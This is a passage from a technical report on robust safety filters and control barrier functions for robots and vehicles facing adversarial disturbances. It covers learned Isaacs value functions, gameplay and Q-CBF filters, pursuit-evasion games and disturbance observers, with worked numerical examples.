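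Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, put the practical limit at five or six state variables. They write that an accurate drone model needs 12 and a walking robot needs 30 to 50. Engineers have usually avoided the limit by simplifying the vehicle model. For a legged robot, a simplified model is valid only near a stable gait, and a hard shove can push the robot out of the region where the filter works.

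### ISAACS: a controller, an opponent and a critic

A neural network can approximate V without a grid, because it only has to fit the states that come up in simulation. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains three networks together. The controller network maps the state to a command. The disturbance network outputs a disturbance within the bound. The critic estimates how safe the situation is after both have acted.

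Each training cycle simulates games between the controller and the disturbance and stores every step. It then adjusts the critic to better satisfy the Isaacs equation on the stored steps. Next, it adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance to lower it. Occasionally, training also plays saved versions against each other and ranks them on a leaderboard, as Hsu and colleagues show on a poster about the method.

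The false solutions described above get in the way here. The plain Isaacs equation does not pull the critic towards a single answer, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, explain, so researchers add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the barrier's γ):

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d))}.

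*MAGICS* (2024), a paper on making this kind of training converge, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends at once. The discounted equation has only one solution, but it is never lower than the true value and is often higher. For example, if a vehicle's margin is 10 for ten steps and then stays at −1 whatever the vehicle does, the true value of its starting state is −1. With γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +0.05, so a filter would classify the state as safe even though failure is certain. With γ = 0.999 the discounted value is −0.89. The discount factor therefore has to end up very close to 1.

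Hsu and colleagues use a learned controller to propose escape paths, but their safety proof relies on a separate check of each path. When a command arrives, the filter simulates applying it for one step and then letting the learned controller steer to safety. It then computes a tube around this path containing all the states that any disturbance within the bound could produce while a tracking law follows the path. If the tube, widened by the vehicle's own size, touches no obstacle, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it uses the last fallback that passed the check.

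They tested this on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. The filter with the tube had no violations. Filters that used the learned networks directly mostly worked but failed occasionally. However, the tube covers every disturbance at once and soon grows wide, which makes its filter conservative. Nguyen and colleagues later wrote that this filter overrode the driver five times as often as the least restrictive filter did.

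### Gameplay filters: one simulated match

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the tube in their gameplay filter, which keeps the trained disturbance network on board and simulates a single match between it and the learned controller for each incoming command. The match begins with the proposed command, after which the controller tries to bring the robot into a backup set, such as a stable stance, within a fixed number of steps. Like other look-ahead switching filters, the gameplay filter passes the command only if the simulated robot reaches the backup set without failing first. Otherwise it applies the learned controller's command.

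The payoff must reflect both whether the robot reaches the backup set and whether it stays safe on the way. Let ℓ(x) be nonnegative exactly when the robot is in the backup set. For each possible arrival time, the score is the smaller of ℓ at that time and the lowest value of g up to then. The payoff is the highest such score over all arrival times, so a late arrival still counts unless the robot fell before it.

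Simulating a single trajectory takes little enough computation to use the full model of a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. Nguyen and colleagues report the first full-model safety filter for legged robots. They tested it on two real robots while people tugged at them and on terrain that the model did not include.

The gameplay filter relies on a single match because, in game theory, a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats all the others. This principle is sound, but it applies only if the disturbance network is the worst opponent for this controller from this state. The tube in ISAACS did not depend on that assumption. The gameplay filter allows more freedom of movement because it considers one learned disturbance instead of every possible disturbance.

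### Policy barriers: sampling the disturbance in flight

A network is also trained for a fixed disturbance bound, so it has to be retrained if the wind gets stronger than the designer expected. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So et al., 2025) avoids this by computing a barrier during operation, without training.

An engineer can build a robust CBF from a chosen control law, such as full braking. The CBF is the law's policy value, which is the smallest safety margin reached under that law and the worst disturbance. The best controller does at least as well as the chosen law, so the policy value never exceeds the best controller's value V, and every state where the policy value is nonnegative belongs to the maximal robust safe set. A poor choice of law shrinks the set of states the CBF certifies as safe, but those states are still safe.

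Computing the exact policy value would require considering every possible disturbance over an infinite time. Instead, in each control cycle the filter draws N random disturbance histories and simulates the chosen policy under each one for T seconds. It takes the lowest margin across all the runs, differentiates it with respect to the current state and uses the result in a quadratic program. Storing the simulated states too far apart in time can make this derivative wrong. For example, a vehicle that brakes from 220 m/s at 50 m/s² reaches its smallest margin after 4.4 seconds, but if the simulation stores only one state per second, the lowest stored margin is at 4 seconds. The computed stopping distance then grows by 4 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, when it should grow by 4.4. Fitting a smooth curve through the stored margins removes most of this error.

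The filter also needs a long enough time horizon. For a simulated Segway, some unsafe states were classified as safe with a five-second horizon, and the filter failed there. Ten seconds was enough, and extending the horizon to thirty seconds made no visible difference.

The filter's weakness against an opponent is that its samples can miss the worst attack. If the opponent can push with up to 25 m/s² in either direction, the filter might draw a new random push at full strength every tenth of a second for five seconds. These pushes mostly cancel, so their total effect on the closing speed has a standard deviation of about 18 m/s, and the worst of 64 samples would typically add a little over 40 m/s. A steady push at full strength adds 125 m/s. Keeping each sampled push constant for the whole run would catch this steady attack, but not one that reverses at the right moment. Knoedler and colleagues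 make the worst case more likely to be sampled by drawing many samples from the corners of the disturbance set, where it often lies, and state that the result is robust only to the disturbances sampled.

The method did well against model error. On a small quadcopter, it ran at 100 Hz on a laptop, using 64 samples and a five-second horizon. It avoided an obstacle on all six test paths, while the version without disturbances collided on every one. The non-robust filter could also avoid the obstacle, but only if α was small enough, and it is hard to know beforehand how small that is. The gain was much smaller on a simulated fifth-scale racing car, where the average number of collisions per lap fell from 4.53 without a filter to 1.23 with the non-robust filter and 1.13 with the robust one. The calculation can also run in real time for a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables avoiding the ground.

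### The Q-CBF theorem

The policy barrier still needs a model of the vehicle in every control cycle, and its quadratic program needs the command to enter that model linearly. Oh and colleagues' 2026 paper removes both requirements by borrowing the quality function from reinforcement learning, which scores a state and an action together. Theirs also includes the disturbance:

Q(x, u, d) = min{g(x), V(f(x, u, d))}.

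The four numbers in the table above are values of Q for the closing vehicle. Once Q is available, the filter can look up how safe each command is without knowing the equations of motion. It solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u ∈ U

subject to min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)).

The function β is strictly increasing with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. It sets how much of the current value must remain after one step, so it is the discrete-time counterpart of α.

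Suppose a vehicle is 160 metres beyond the minimum separation and closing at 50 m/s, which gives V = 110. The proposed command is to coast, and each command lasts one second. Coasting could reduce V to −15 after the opponent's best reply, so a switching filter brakes at the full 50 m/s². With β(r) = 0.5r, the Q-CBF filter must keep V at or above 55, so it brakes at about 23 m/s².

The theorem states that V is a valid robust CBF throughout the maximal robust safe set, for every such β. In the Isaacs equation, V(x) is the minimum of two terms, one of which is max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)). The best command therefore keeps the worst-case next value at or above V(x). If V(x) ≥ 0, then β(V(x)) ≤ V(x), so this command also satisfies the constraint. Any command that satisfies the constraint leads to a state with V ≥ β(V(x)) ≥ 0, which is still in the set, so the filter's program has a solution at every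 step.

Actuator limits do not leave this filter without a solution, as they did many earlier filters, because V already accounts for them. But the theorem assumes the exact V and Q and an exact minimum over d, and none of these is available for a vehicle with many state variables.

### The learned version

Oh and colleagues approximate Q with the same kind of adversarial training as ISAACS, but make two changes to strengthen the opponent. The disturbance network receives the command as well as the state, as the Isaacs equation requires. It also learns at a faster rate than the controller, so that it stays close to the best reply as the controller changes. *MAGICS* proves that its own training scheme converges locally, to a point where no small adjustment to the opponent improves its attack, though a very different attack might still be stronger.

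After this training, the disturbance network has learned to attack the final controller. But the filter will issue different commands from that controller, because it stays near the desired command where possible. The researchers therefore train a second disturbance network against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs. During operation, the filter passes each candidate command to this second network and evaluates Q with the disturbance it returns, instead of searching over all disturbances.

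This shortcut has a proven but limited guarantee. If no small change to the disturbance network's parameters would lower the critic's estimate, then a command that passes the test also passes it for all sufficiently similar networks. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who attacks in some other way, and it applies only to the critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

### The pendulum and the quadruped

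The first test used an inverted pendulum like the one Alan and colleagues had studied, but with a limit of 20 on the control input. The pendulum fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, a grid computation can find the true maximal robust safe set, and the learned set nearly matched it.

The two hand-made barriers in the comparison covered much less. The pendulum's equations imply that full control can save an upright pendulum rotating at up to about 3 radians per second, even against the worst disturbance. A barrier that the researchers derived from a full-strength recovery manoeuvre allows only about 1 radian per second, because it assumes the weakest net deceleration throughout the manoeuvre, although this occurs only at 60 degrees. Alan and colleagues' original barrier, which did not account for the input limit, allows 0.5 radians per second.

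To test safety, Oh and colleagues held each filter's commands fixed and computed on the grid the most damaging disturbance for that filter. They started 20 trajectories near the edge of each safe set, and all of them stayed safe. So on the pendulum, the learned filter was no safer than the others, but it allowed far more movement.

The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An opponent could push anywhere on its body, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot failed if any monitored corner of its torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. A simple path-following controller directed it to walk to the right. Each method was tested in 50 trials.

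| Method | Safe trials out of 50 | Share safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | 16% |
| Switching filter | 19 | 38% |
| Q-CBF | 50 | 100% |

The switching filter also chattered between the two controllers and often kept the robot from making progress. Q-CBF made smaller changes to the commands, and the robot walked steadily.

### What the gap says about approximation error

With an exact value function, both filters would have kept the system safe in every trial that started from a safe state. A switching filter that waits until the last safe moment is as safe as one that intervenes early, provided it identifies that moment correctly. The switching filter's failures in 31 of 50 trials must therefore come from errors in the learned networks. Oh and colleagues argue that last-minute intervention amplifies these errors.

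Suppose the closing vehicle's learned value is 20 metres too high everywhere. The vehicle starts 1,000 metres beyond the minimum separation at 200 m/s, its controller keeps commanding it to coast, and the opponent keeps accelerating at 25 m/s². With the switching filter, the true value falls below zero after about half a second. The filter then brakes fully, and the vehicle ends up 20 metres inside the minimum. A continuous filter with α(h) = 0.5h brakes from the start and keeps the true value above zero for 4.8 seconds. But if the attack continues, the learned value still decays to zero, and this vehicle also ends up 20 metres inside the minimum.

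Continuous correction therefore delays failure but does not remove the error. It prevents failure if the attack or the desired command changes during the delay. Such a change is plausible for a walking robot, whose legs and balance change with every step, but less so for an aircraft chased by a determined pursuer. The two filters also depend on different networks. The switching filter applies the learned fallback controller's commands, including its mistakes, whereas Q-CBF searches for a command that the critic rates as safe. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using different networks from the effect of continuous correction.

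### The attack that training misses

The opponent in the quadruped test was the same disturbance network that the Q-CBF filter uses to check its commands, so the filter could predict the attacker's response to each candidate command. Its perfect record therefore shows that it can beat an attacker it can predict, and the test may have favored it over the switching filter. The pendulum test was harder in this respect because each filter faced a new attack computed specifically against it. Computing such an attack on a grid is infeasible with 36 state variables, but one could train a new opponent against each finished filter and measure how often the opponent wins.

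Fifty safe trials also rule out only failure rates above about 6% against this one attacker, at 95% confidence. Extra checks can tighten such figures; Oh and colleagues suggest simulated matches during operation, as in the gameplay filter, or statistical calibration on test runs. But a statistical guarantee assumes that operation resembles the test runs, and an opposing pilot looks for situations that differ from them.

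Recent work by Rao and colleagues also shows a gap between theory and experiment. They train a single policy for both the task and safety, so it needs no separate filter. In theory, once training has converged, the policy keeps the system safe at all times under adversarial disturbances. In their experiments with neural networks, violations were close to zero, but some still occurred.

A stronger artificial opponent doesn't always make a safety filter better. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies robots that predict the results of their actions with a model learned from camera images. Random samples from such a model can miss rare but serious outcomes, so the method searches for the worst case directly. An unrestricted search finds outcomes that could never happen, such as a car that seems to swerve into an obstacle while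 driving straight past it, and the filter then forbids safe actions. The method therefore limits the search to outcomes that resemble real data, which cut the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%.

Real data can show the likely effects of gravity, friction and a slippery spatula, but they are less useful for predicting a human opponent, who may choose an action because the other side has never seen it.

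## How the size of the disturbance bound shrinks the safe set

Raising the disturbance bound protects against a stronger opponent but shrinks the safe set. The closing-vehicle example has an exact formula for the safe set, which shows how quickly it shrinks.

### Braking

As before, the vehicle can brake at up to u_max = 50 m/s². Against an opponent who accelerates towards it at up to d̄, the distance it needs beyond the minimum separation at closing speed v is

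v²/(2(u_max − d̄)).

This is the undisturbed stopping distance multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ = d̄/u_max is the ratio of disturbance to control authority. The table gives results for a closing speed of 200 m/s. The fourth column is the distance at which the robust filter with α(h) = 0.5h first lets the vehicle coast, and the last column is the highest safe closing speed at 400 metres.

| d̄ | ρ | Distance needed | Coasting allowed from | Safe closing speed at 400 m |
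|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0 | 400 m | 800 m | 200 m/s |
| 25 m/s² | 0.5 | 800 m | 1,600 m | 141 m/s |
| 40 m/s² | 0.8 | 2,000 m | 4,000 m | 89 m/s |
| 45 m/s² | 0.9 | 4,000 m | 8,000 m | 63 m/s |

The first 25 m/s² of disturbance adds 400 metres to the stopping distance, and the step from 40 to 45 adds 2,000. Small errors in the bound therefore matter more as ρ approaches 1. Raising d̄ from 25 to 26 m/s² adds 33 metres, while raising it from 45 to 46 adds 1,000. An error in the vehicle's own braking has the same effect, since u_max and d̄ enter the formula only through their difference, u_max − d̄. If the opponent can reach 45 m/s² and the brakes deliver 49 instead of 50, the vehicle needs another 1,000 metres.

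At d̄ = 50 the opponent can cancel the brakes completely. A vehicle that is already closing then keeps closing at the same speed, however far away it starts, so the only safe states are those with no closing speed. Above 50 the opponent can always build up closing speed, so no state is safe over an unlimited horizon.

Safety can still be guaranteed for a limited time. With d̄ = 60, the closing speed rises by 10 m/s every second even under full braking. A vehicle initially closing at 200 m/s covers 2,500 metres in ten seconds, so it is safe for those ten seconds if it starts at least that far beyond the minimum separation. For twenty seconds, it needs 6,000 metres.

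### Sidestepping

Aircraft that meet head-on avoid each other by turning, so a sideways version of the calculation is closer to what a pilot does. Suppose the two are on a collision course with closing speed v. The filtered aircraft accelerates sideways at u_max, and the opponent accelerates the same way at d̄ to stay in front of it. After t seconds they are (u_max − d̄)t²/2 metres apart sideways. To build up a miss distance R before they meet, the aircraft has to start at a range of at least

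v√(2R/(u_max − d̄)).

For a miss distance of 150 metres and a closing speed of 536 m/s (1,200 miles per hour), and again with u_max = 50 m/s², this gives:

| d̄ | Time needed | Range needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 2.4 s | 1,310 m |
| 25 m/s² | 3.5 s | 1,860 m |
| 40 m/s² | 5.5 s | 2,940 m |
| 45 m/s² | 7.7 s | 4,150 m |

Raising d̄ from 0 to 45 m/s² cuts the available acceleration to a tenth, which increases the braking distance tenfold but the sidestepping range only about threefold. Braking has to remove a fixed amount of speed, so it takes ten times as long. Sideways displacement grows with the square of time, so sidestepping a fixed distance takes only √10 times as long. Both requirements still become infinite when d̄ reaches u_max. This is the case for two aircraft with the same turning acceleration, because the opponent can match every sidestep.

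Like the braking calculation, this one is an illustration and does not model a fighter. A jet has to roll before it can turn, and one second of rolling would add at least 536 metres to every range in the table. The formula gives the gap when the aircraft draw level, but they are closest slightly earlier, when the gap is up to 4 metres smaller. The model does not hold for the last row, because after 7.7 seconds at 45 m/s² the opponent would be moving sideways at almost 350 m/s, which exceeds its total airspeed if each aircraft flies at 268 m/s.

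### Several constraints at once

An aircraft may have to avoid an opponent ahead, a wingman beside it and the ground below, each with its own barrier. The filter needs one command that satisfies all the barrier conditions, and such a command may not exist even if each condition is easy to satisfy alone.

*Robust Safety Critical Control Under Multiple State and Input Constraints* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem geometrically. Each barrier condition permits the commands on one side of a flat boundary, and the actuator limits add more such boundaries. The commands that satisfy all these constraints form a convex region, which can become empty.

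Suppose that avoiding the vehicle ahead requires braking of at least 25 m/s² and avoiding the vehicle behind requires braking of at most 35 m/s². Without a disturbance, the filter can use any value in between. To guard against a disturbance of up to 5 m/s² in either direction, it must allow for a forward push when checking the gap ahead and a backward push when checking the gap behind. The limits become at least 30 and at most 30, which leaves a single command. With a disturbance of up to 6 m/s², they become at least 31 and at most 29, so no command satisfies both, although the brakes could satisfy either one alone. Both margins are needed even though the disturbance can't push both ways at once, because the filter must set the command before the direction of the push is known.

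Without disturbances or actuator limits, the conflict is easier to rule out. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several outputs, such as height and speed, are always compatible if the inputs can influence each output independently. The proof relies on the gap between each pair of limits, and a disturbance narrows that gap.

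In *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025) worked out how much of the safe set remains when both disturbances and actuator limits are present. They studied a vehicle that must stay between two parallel walls, which may move together. Let L be the distance between the walls, w the largest disturbance, a the control authority that remains after the worst disturbance, and v the vehicle's speed relative to the walls.

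Their barriers use stopping distance, like the one for the closing vehicle. The margin to the wall ahead is the distance to it minus v²/(2a). The margin to the wall behind is the distance to that wall plus v²/(2a), a credit for moving away from it. Near the wall ahead the vehicle has to brake hard. But braking uses up the credit, and the barrier for the wall behind limits how fast its margin may shrink, so it also limits the braking. With α(h) = αh for both barriers, the range of commands that satisfies both has width

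αaL/|v| − 2w.

The range is narrowest at the highest speed in the safe set, √(2aL). Requiring it to be nonempty there gives the condition

α ≥ 2w√(2/(aL)).

Spiller and colleagues prove that under this condition the filter always has a solution within the actuator limits. A larger disturbance raises the required α in two ways, because w appears in the numerator and also reduces a.

The example is a 1-kilogram aerial vehicle changing its flight level inside a 20-metre corridor that moves at 1 m/s. Most of the vehicle's thrust counters gravity, so it can accelerate upwards at only 5.13 m/s². The disturbance can reach 5 m/s², which leaves a = 0.13 m/s² and a ratio ρ of about 0.97. The condition then requires α ≥ 8.67 per second. At α = 2, some states in the safe set have no permitted command. In simulation, vehicles with too small an α left the corridor.

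Halving the disturbance to 2.5 m/s² would reduce the required α to about 0.97 per second and raise the highest safe speed relative to the corridor from 2.3 to 10.3 m/s. An α of 8.67 keeps the program solvable, but it lets the vehicle lose more than half its margin in a tenth of a second, so the filter intervenes late and needs a fast control loop.

This particular conflict comes from how the barriers are written. The closing-vehicle barrier ignores relative speed once the vehicles are separating. If the corridor barriers did the same, the barrier for the wall behind would not constrain a vehicle moving away from it, and full braking would always satisfy the barrier for the wall ahead. The safe set would stay the same, and the filter would have a solution for any α.

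Other conflicts are real, because the overlap of two safe sets is not always a safe set. A vehicle on a straight line, with one vehicle approaching from ahead and another from behind, could escape either one by moving away, but it cannot escape both if they keep coming. Its state can be inside the safe set for each threat and still be unsafe.

Several methods can detect such conflicts before flight or steer the vehicle away from them. For linear systems in which several barriers depend on the same combination of inputs, Mousavi and colleagues derive explicit inequalities that determine when a permitted command exists. If the actuator limits have a compatible shape, linear programs can check a whole region of states exactly. Dong and colleagues measure the volume of the region of permitted commands and add a barrier that keeps this volume from reaching zero, including under disturbances. The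 vehicle then avoids states where almost no permitted commands remain. These methods do not give the vehicle more control authority, so they cannot rescue one that two opponents have already trapped.

### Robust dynamic safety margins

Freire and colleagues avoid the conflict by starting from one stabilising controller, which can bring the vehicle to rest at any chosen reference point, and building all the barriers around it. They treat the reference point as part of the state. A robust dynamic safety margin measures how close the vehicle would come to breaking each constraint, under the worst disturbance, if the reference stopped moving now and this controller took over.

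The filter sets both the command and the speed of the reference. It can always freeze the reference and apply the stabilising controller's command. This satisfies every constraint, including the actuator limits, because every margin was calculated for that controller. The quadratic program therefore has a solution at every state in the safe set.

Freire and colleagues give two ways to calculate the margin. The first uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the reference point and grows with distance from it. The disturbance can push the vehicle up to a certain level of V, and the controller prevents it from going higher. A reference point is acceptable if the region where V is below that level touches no constraint. The second surrounds a simulated trajectory with a tube, as ISAACS does. The tube widens over time towards a limit proportional to the disturbance bound.

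Both robust filters were tested on a double integrator that had to stay within 0.8 metres of the origin and below 1.5 m/s. Its control acceleration was limited to 20 m/s² and the disturbance to 2 m/s². The nominal controller tried to drive it to a point 1 metre away, outside the position limit, but both filters kept it within every constraint. With a filter that ignored the disturbance, at times no permitted command satisfied the constraints, so they had to be relaxed and the system slightly exceeded them. The results were similar for a pendulum with a 12-degree limit, where the disturbance was less than 4% of the control acceleration.

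These disturbances are mild compared with those from a hostile aircraft, and the safe set shrinks quickly as they grow. With the gains in the double-integrator example, the formulas for the Lyapunov version keep the reference about 0.28 metres from the position limit, and this distance is proportional to the disturbance bound. Above a bound of about 3.4 m/s², the safe set is empty because the region guaranteed by V no longer fits within the speed limit. At that bound, the actuators would still have more than 16 m/s² to spare, enough to stop from the maximum speed in 7 centimetres.

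The tube version moved faster at first but settled even further from the position limit, because the tube's shape matched the constraint poorly. Freire and colleagues suggest measuring distance differently to get a tighter tube. The guarantee that a command always exists is valuable, but it requires a safe set that may be far smaller than the vehicle's capabilities allow.

### The homicidal chauffeur

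A single ratio of disturbance to control authority describes two vehicles on a line. If the vehicles can turn, who wins depends on their speed, their turning ability and the size of the danger zone. The standard example is the homicidal chauffeur game, which Isaacs posed in 1951. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) traces the game's history, including Antony Merz's detailed analysis in his doctoral thesis.

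A car chases a pedestrian across an unbounded plane. The car is faster but cannot turn more tightly than a minimum radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The car wins if it comes within a capture radius of the pedestrian. If a safety filter protects the pedestrian, the car is the disturbance, and the safe set contains the positions from which the pedestrian can avoid capture forever.

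The pedestrian's best tactic is to wait until the car is close and then step aside. The car overshoots and has to come round again. It may have to drive away first to make room for the turn, since it cannot turn sharply enough to hit someone standing beside it.

Let μ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and l the capture radius divided by the car's turning radius. In Isaacs's solution, the car can force a capture from every starting position if

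l > √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1.

If l is smaller than the right-hand side, some starting positions keep the evader safe forever. The table applies this threshold to a pursuer with roughly the speed and turning acceleration of a jet. The last column gives the speed the evader must exceed to have a safe set.

| Pursuer's speed | Turning acceleration | Turning radius | Capture radius | Evader's speed |
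|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 50 m/s² | 800 m | 150 m | 120 m/s |
| 400 m/s | 50 m/s² | 3,200 m | 150 m | 122 m/s |
| 200 m/s | 25 m/s² | 1,600 m | 150 m | 86 m/s |
| 200 m/s | 50 m/s² | 800 m | 50 m | 70 m/s |

In all four rows, the evader can be much slower than the pursuer and still stay safe forever, so comparing only their speeds would wrongly suggest that the evader has no safe set. Doubling the pursuer's speed hardly helps the pursuer, because its turning radius quadruples at the same turning acceleration. Halving the pursuer's turning acceleration or reducing its capture radius makes a large difference.

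The comparison overstates the evader's agility, since no aircraft can change direction instantly. In the related game of two cars, both players have a minimum turning radius, and researchers have also mapped its regions of capture and escape. Adding players makes the analysis harder. *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* (2023) derives a winning condition for two pursuers against one evader. The condition involves seven variables, including speed ratios, turning radii and capture radii, so the researchers had to fix some of them to draw the boundary.

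The pursuer's endurance also matters. *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) considers a pursuer with constant speed, a minimum turning radius and a maximum range, after which it is no longer a threat. The researchers map where such a pursuer endangers a vehicle and plan routes around those zones. These routes outperformed those of more conservative methods without putting the vehicle in more danger.

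All of these calculations assume that each player knows what the other can do. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies a pedestrian who hides its top speed from a car that assumes the fastest speed it has seen so far is the pedestrian's limit. In one simulation, the pedestrian moved at 0.2 of the car's speed until the car had committed itself, then switched to 0.3, which delayed capture from 17 to 20 seconds. Hiding its speed helps the pedestrian only from some starting positions, and from others moving slowly wastes time. The car cannot protect itself by assuming the worst, because overestimating the pedestrian's speed also leads it to choose the wrong manoeuvre.

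When an opponent hides its full acceleration, the consequences for a safety filter can be much worse than a loss of three seconds. Suppose an opponent has never accelerated at more than 25 m/s², so the designer uses that figure as the disturbance bound. The closing vehicle is 800 metres beyond the minimum separation at 200 m/s, at the edge of the safe set computed from that bound, when the opponent accelerates at 45 m/s². The vehicle brakes fully but still crosses the minimum separation with a closing speed of about 179 m/s.

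### Three causes of a small safe set

A filter may keep a vehicle far from an opponent because the opponent is capable, because the disturbance bound is loose or because the barrier is poor. The filter's behaviour alone may not be enough to tell which of these is the cause. In each case below, the vehicle approaches at 200 m/s and the filter keeps it at least 1,600 metres beyond the minimum separation.

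| Cause | Opponent's true limit | Disturbance bound | Barrier | Distance really needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable opponent | 37.5 m/s² | 37.5 m/s² | stopping distance | 1,600 m |
| Loose bound | 25 m/s² | 37.5 m/s² | stopping distance | 800 m |
| Poor barrier | 25 m/s² | 25 m/s² | r − r_min − v/γ | 800 m |

The poor barrier is the simple combination of distance and speed from the start of the report. With γ = 0.125 per second, the largest value that works at this speed against a disturbance of 25 m/s², it requires twice the stopping distance. At 100 m/s it requires 800 metres, four times the 200 the vehicle needs. A designer can detect an unnecessarily small safe set by comparing it with the maximal robust safe set for the same bound, which can be computed at least for a model with few state variables. The double integrator of Freire and colleagues has the same problem, since its safe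 set disappears at a disturbance bound well below what its actuators can counter.

The choice of manoeuvre can matter even more than the formula. At a closing speed of 536 m/s with d̄ = 45 m/s², a barrier based on braking in a straight line would require almost 29 kilometres of room, compared with about 4 for the sidestep. At low speeds braking needs less room, so a good barrier should allow both.

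A loose bound is harder to spot, because the number may be the opponent's true peak acceleration. In the braking example with d̄ = 45 m/s², the stop takes 40 seconds. An opponent accelerating at that limit throughout would gain 1,800 m/s, which no fighter can do. It may well reach 45 m/s² for a moment, but the bound permits that acceleration indefinitely. Less pessimistic disturbance models can rule out sustained acceleration and recover much of the lost safe set, provided their extra assumptions are true of the opponent.

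If the opponent really is that capable, no filter can recover the lost part of the safe set. Once the vehicle in the first row comes closer than 1,600 metres at 200 m/s, the opponent can force it inside the minimum separation by accelerating. The designer then has to change the problem by slowing the vehicle's approach, giving it stronger brakes, or accepting a smaller miss distance. Halving the closing speed cuts the distance to 400 metres. In the sidestepping example with d̄ = 45 m/s², accepting a miss distance of 50 metres instead of 150 reduces the range from 4,150 to about 2,400 metres. The people responsible for the aircraft have to decide how much risk to accept when choosing the miss distance.

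## Estimating or budgeting the disturbance to reduce conservatism

A robust filter guards against the worst disturbance within its bound at every moment, even when the opponent has flown straight for a minute. The tunable ISSf filters of Alan and colleagues reduce this conservatism by shrinking the correction as the system moves away from the boundary of the safe set. Other filters replace the fixed bound with something tighter: an estimate of the current disturbance, a bound fitted to past data, or a limit on the disturbance's total over time. Each replacement requires an extra assumption about the disturbance, and an opponent may be able to violate that assumption.

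### Disturbance observers

The filter knows what it commanded and can measure how the vehicle moved, so it can work out the disturbance from the difference. If the closing vehicle brakes at 30 m/s² but its closing speed falls by only 10 m/s every second, the opponent must be accelerating towards it at 20 m/s². Calculating this directly would mean differentiating the measured speed, which amplifies sensor noise. A disturbance observer avoids the derivative by using an internal variable z. For the closing vehicle, the estimate d̂ is

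d̂ = z + kv, ż = k(u − d̂)

where k is the observer's gain. Since v̇ = −u + d, the estimate changes at the rate k(d − d̂). It therefore always moves towards the true disturbance, and a larger k makes it move faster.

The estimate lags behind when the disturbance changes. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, limits the error using a bound ē₀ on the initial error and a bound ω on how fast the disturbance can change. Without model error, the estimation error never exceeds

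η(t) = ē₀e^(−kt) + (ω/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

which settles at ω/k. The filter then includes the estimate in the barrier condition and keeps a worst-case term only for the error:

L_f h + L_g h·u + L_p h·d̂ − ‖L_p h‖η ≥ −α(h).

Once the observer has settled, the margin depends on how fast the disturbance can change, not how large it is. A strong but steady wind requires almost no margin, while an opponent who can reverse quickly requires a large one.

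Suppose the opponent takes one second to go from coasting to its full acceleration of 25 m/s², so ω is 25 m/s³, and k is 10 per second. Then η settles at 2.5 m/s². At 1,000 metres beyond the minimum separation and 200 m/s, the robust filter requires 37.5 m/s² of braking whatever the opponent is doing. With the observer, the same barrier requires 12.5 + d̂ + η, which is 15 m/s² while the opponent coasts. This requirement would rise to 22.5 m/s² if the opponent could reach full acceleration in a quarter of a second, and to 37.5 m/s², the same as the robust filter's, if it could do so in a tenth of a second.

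Wang and Xu (2022), in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, handle the estimation error differently. With α(h) = γh, they subtract

ω²/(2νβ) + β‖L_p h‖²/(4k − 2ν − 2γ)

in place of ‖L_p h‖η, where ν and β are positive constants that the designer chooses. This keeps the vehicle in the set where h is at least ‖d̂ − d‖²/(2β), which expands towards the full safe set as the estimate improves. For the closing vehicle with k = ν = 10, γ = 0.5 and β = 3, the two terms add up to 20.5, compared with 20 for the simpler version. If the designer does not know ω, dropping the first term leaves an ISSf guarantee.

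Wang and Xu simulated a robot arm with two joints and a missile whose angle of attack had to stay between −10 and 10 to avoid a stall. They gave their observer-based filter and a robust CBF the same disturbance bounds. Their filter kept both systems safe and followed the desired motion more closely than the robust CBF did, although the paper shows this only in plots. The missile was harder because one disturbance changed the angle of attack more directly than the control input did. The filter tracked the desired angle best with an extended observer, which also estimates the disturbance's derivatives but needs bounds on them too.

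### What an estimate cannot replace

An observer reduces the braking inside the safe set but hardly enlarges the set, because it measures only the opponent's current acceleration. At 200 m/s, stopping against the opponent's full acceleration takes eight seconds, and the opponent can change its acceleration in that time. The example above therefore kept the barrier built for 25 m/s², since a barrier that assumes a coasting opponent would let the vehicle come too close.

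The rate limit slightly reduces the distance the vehicle needs, from 800 metres to about 707, because a coasting opponent now needs a second to reach full acceleration.

The vehicle also needs enough control authority to counter the disturbance once the observer has estimated it. In Fikri's simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot, the filter kept the robot safe under all 16 combinations of model error, but it used up to 1.173 newton-metres of motor torque, and the limit was 1.18. Wang and Xu's condition for a permitted command to exist is stricter than the robust CBF's, because it allows for an estimate at least twice as large as the disturbance bound.

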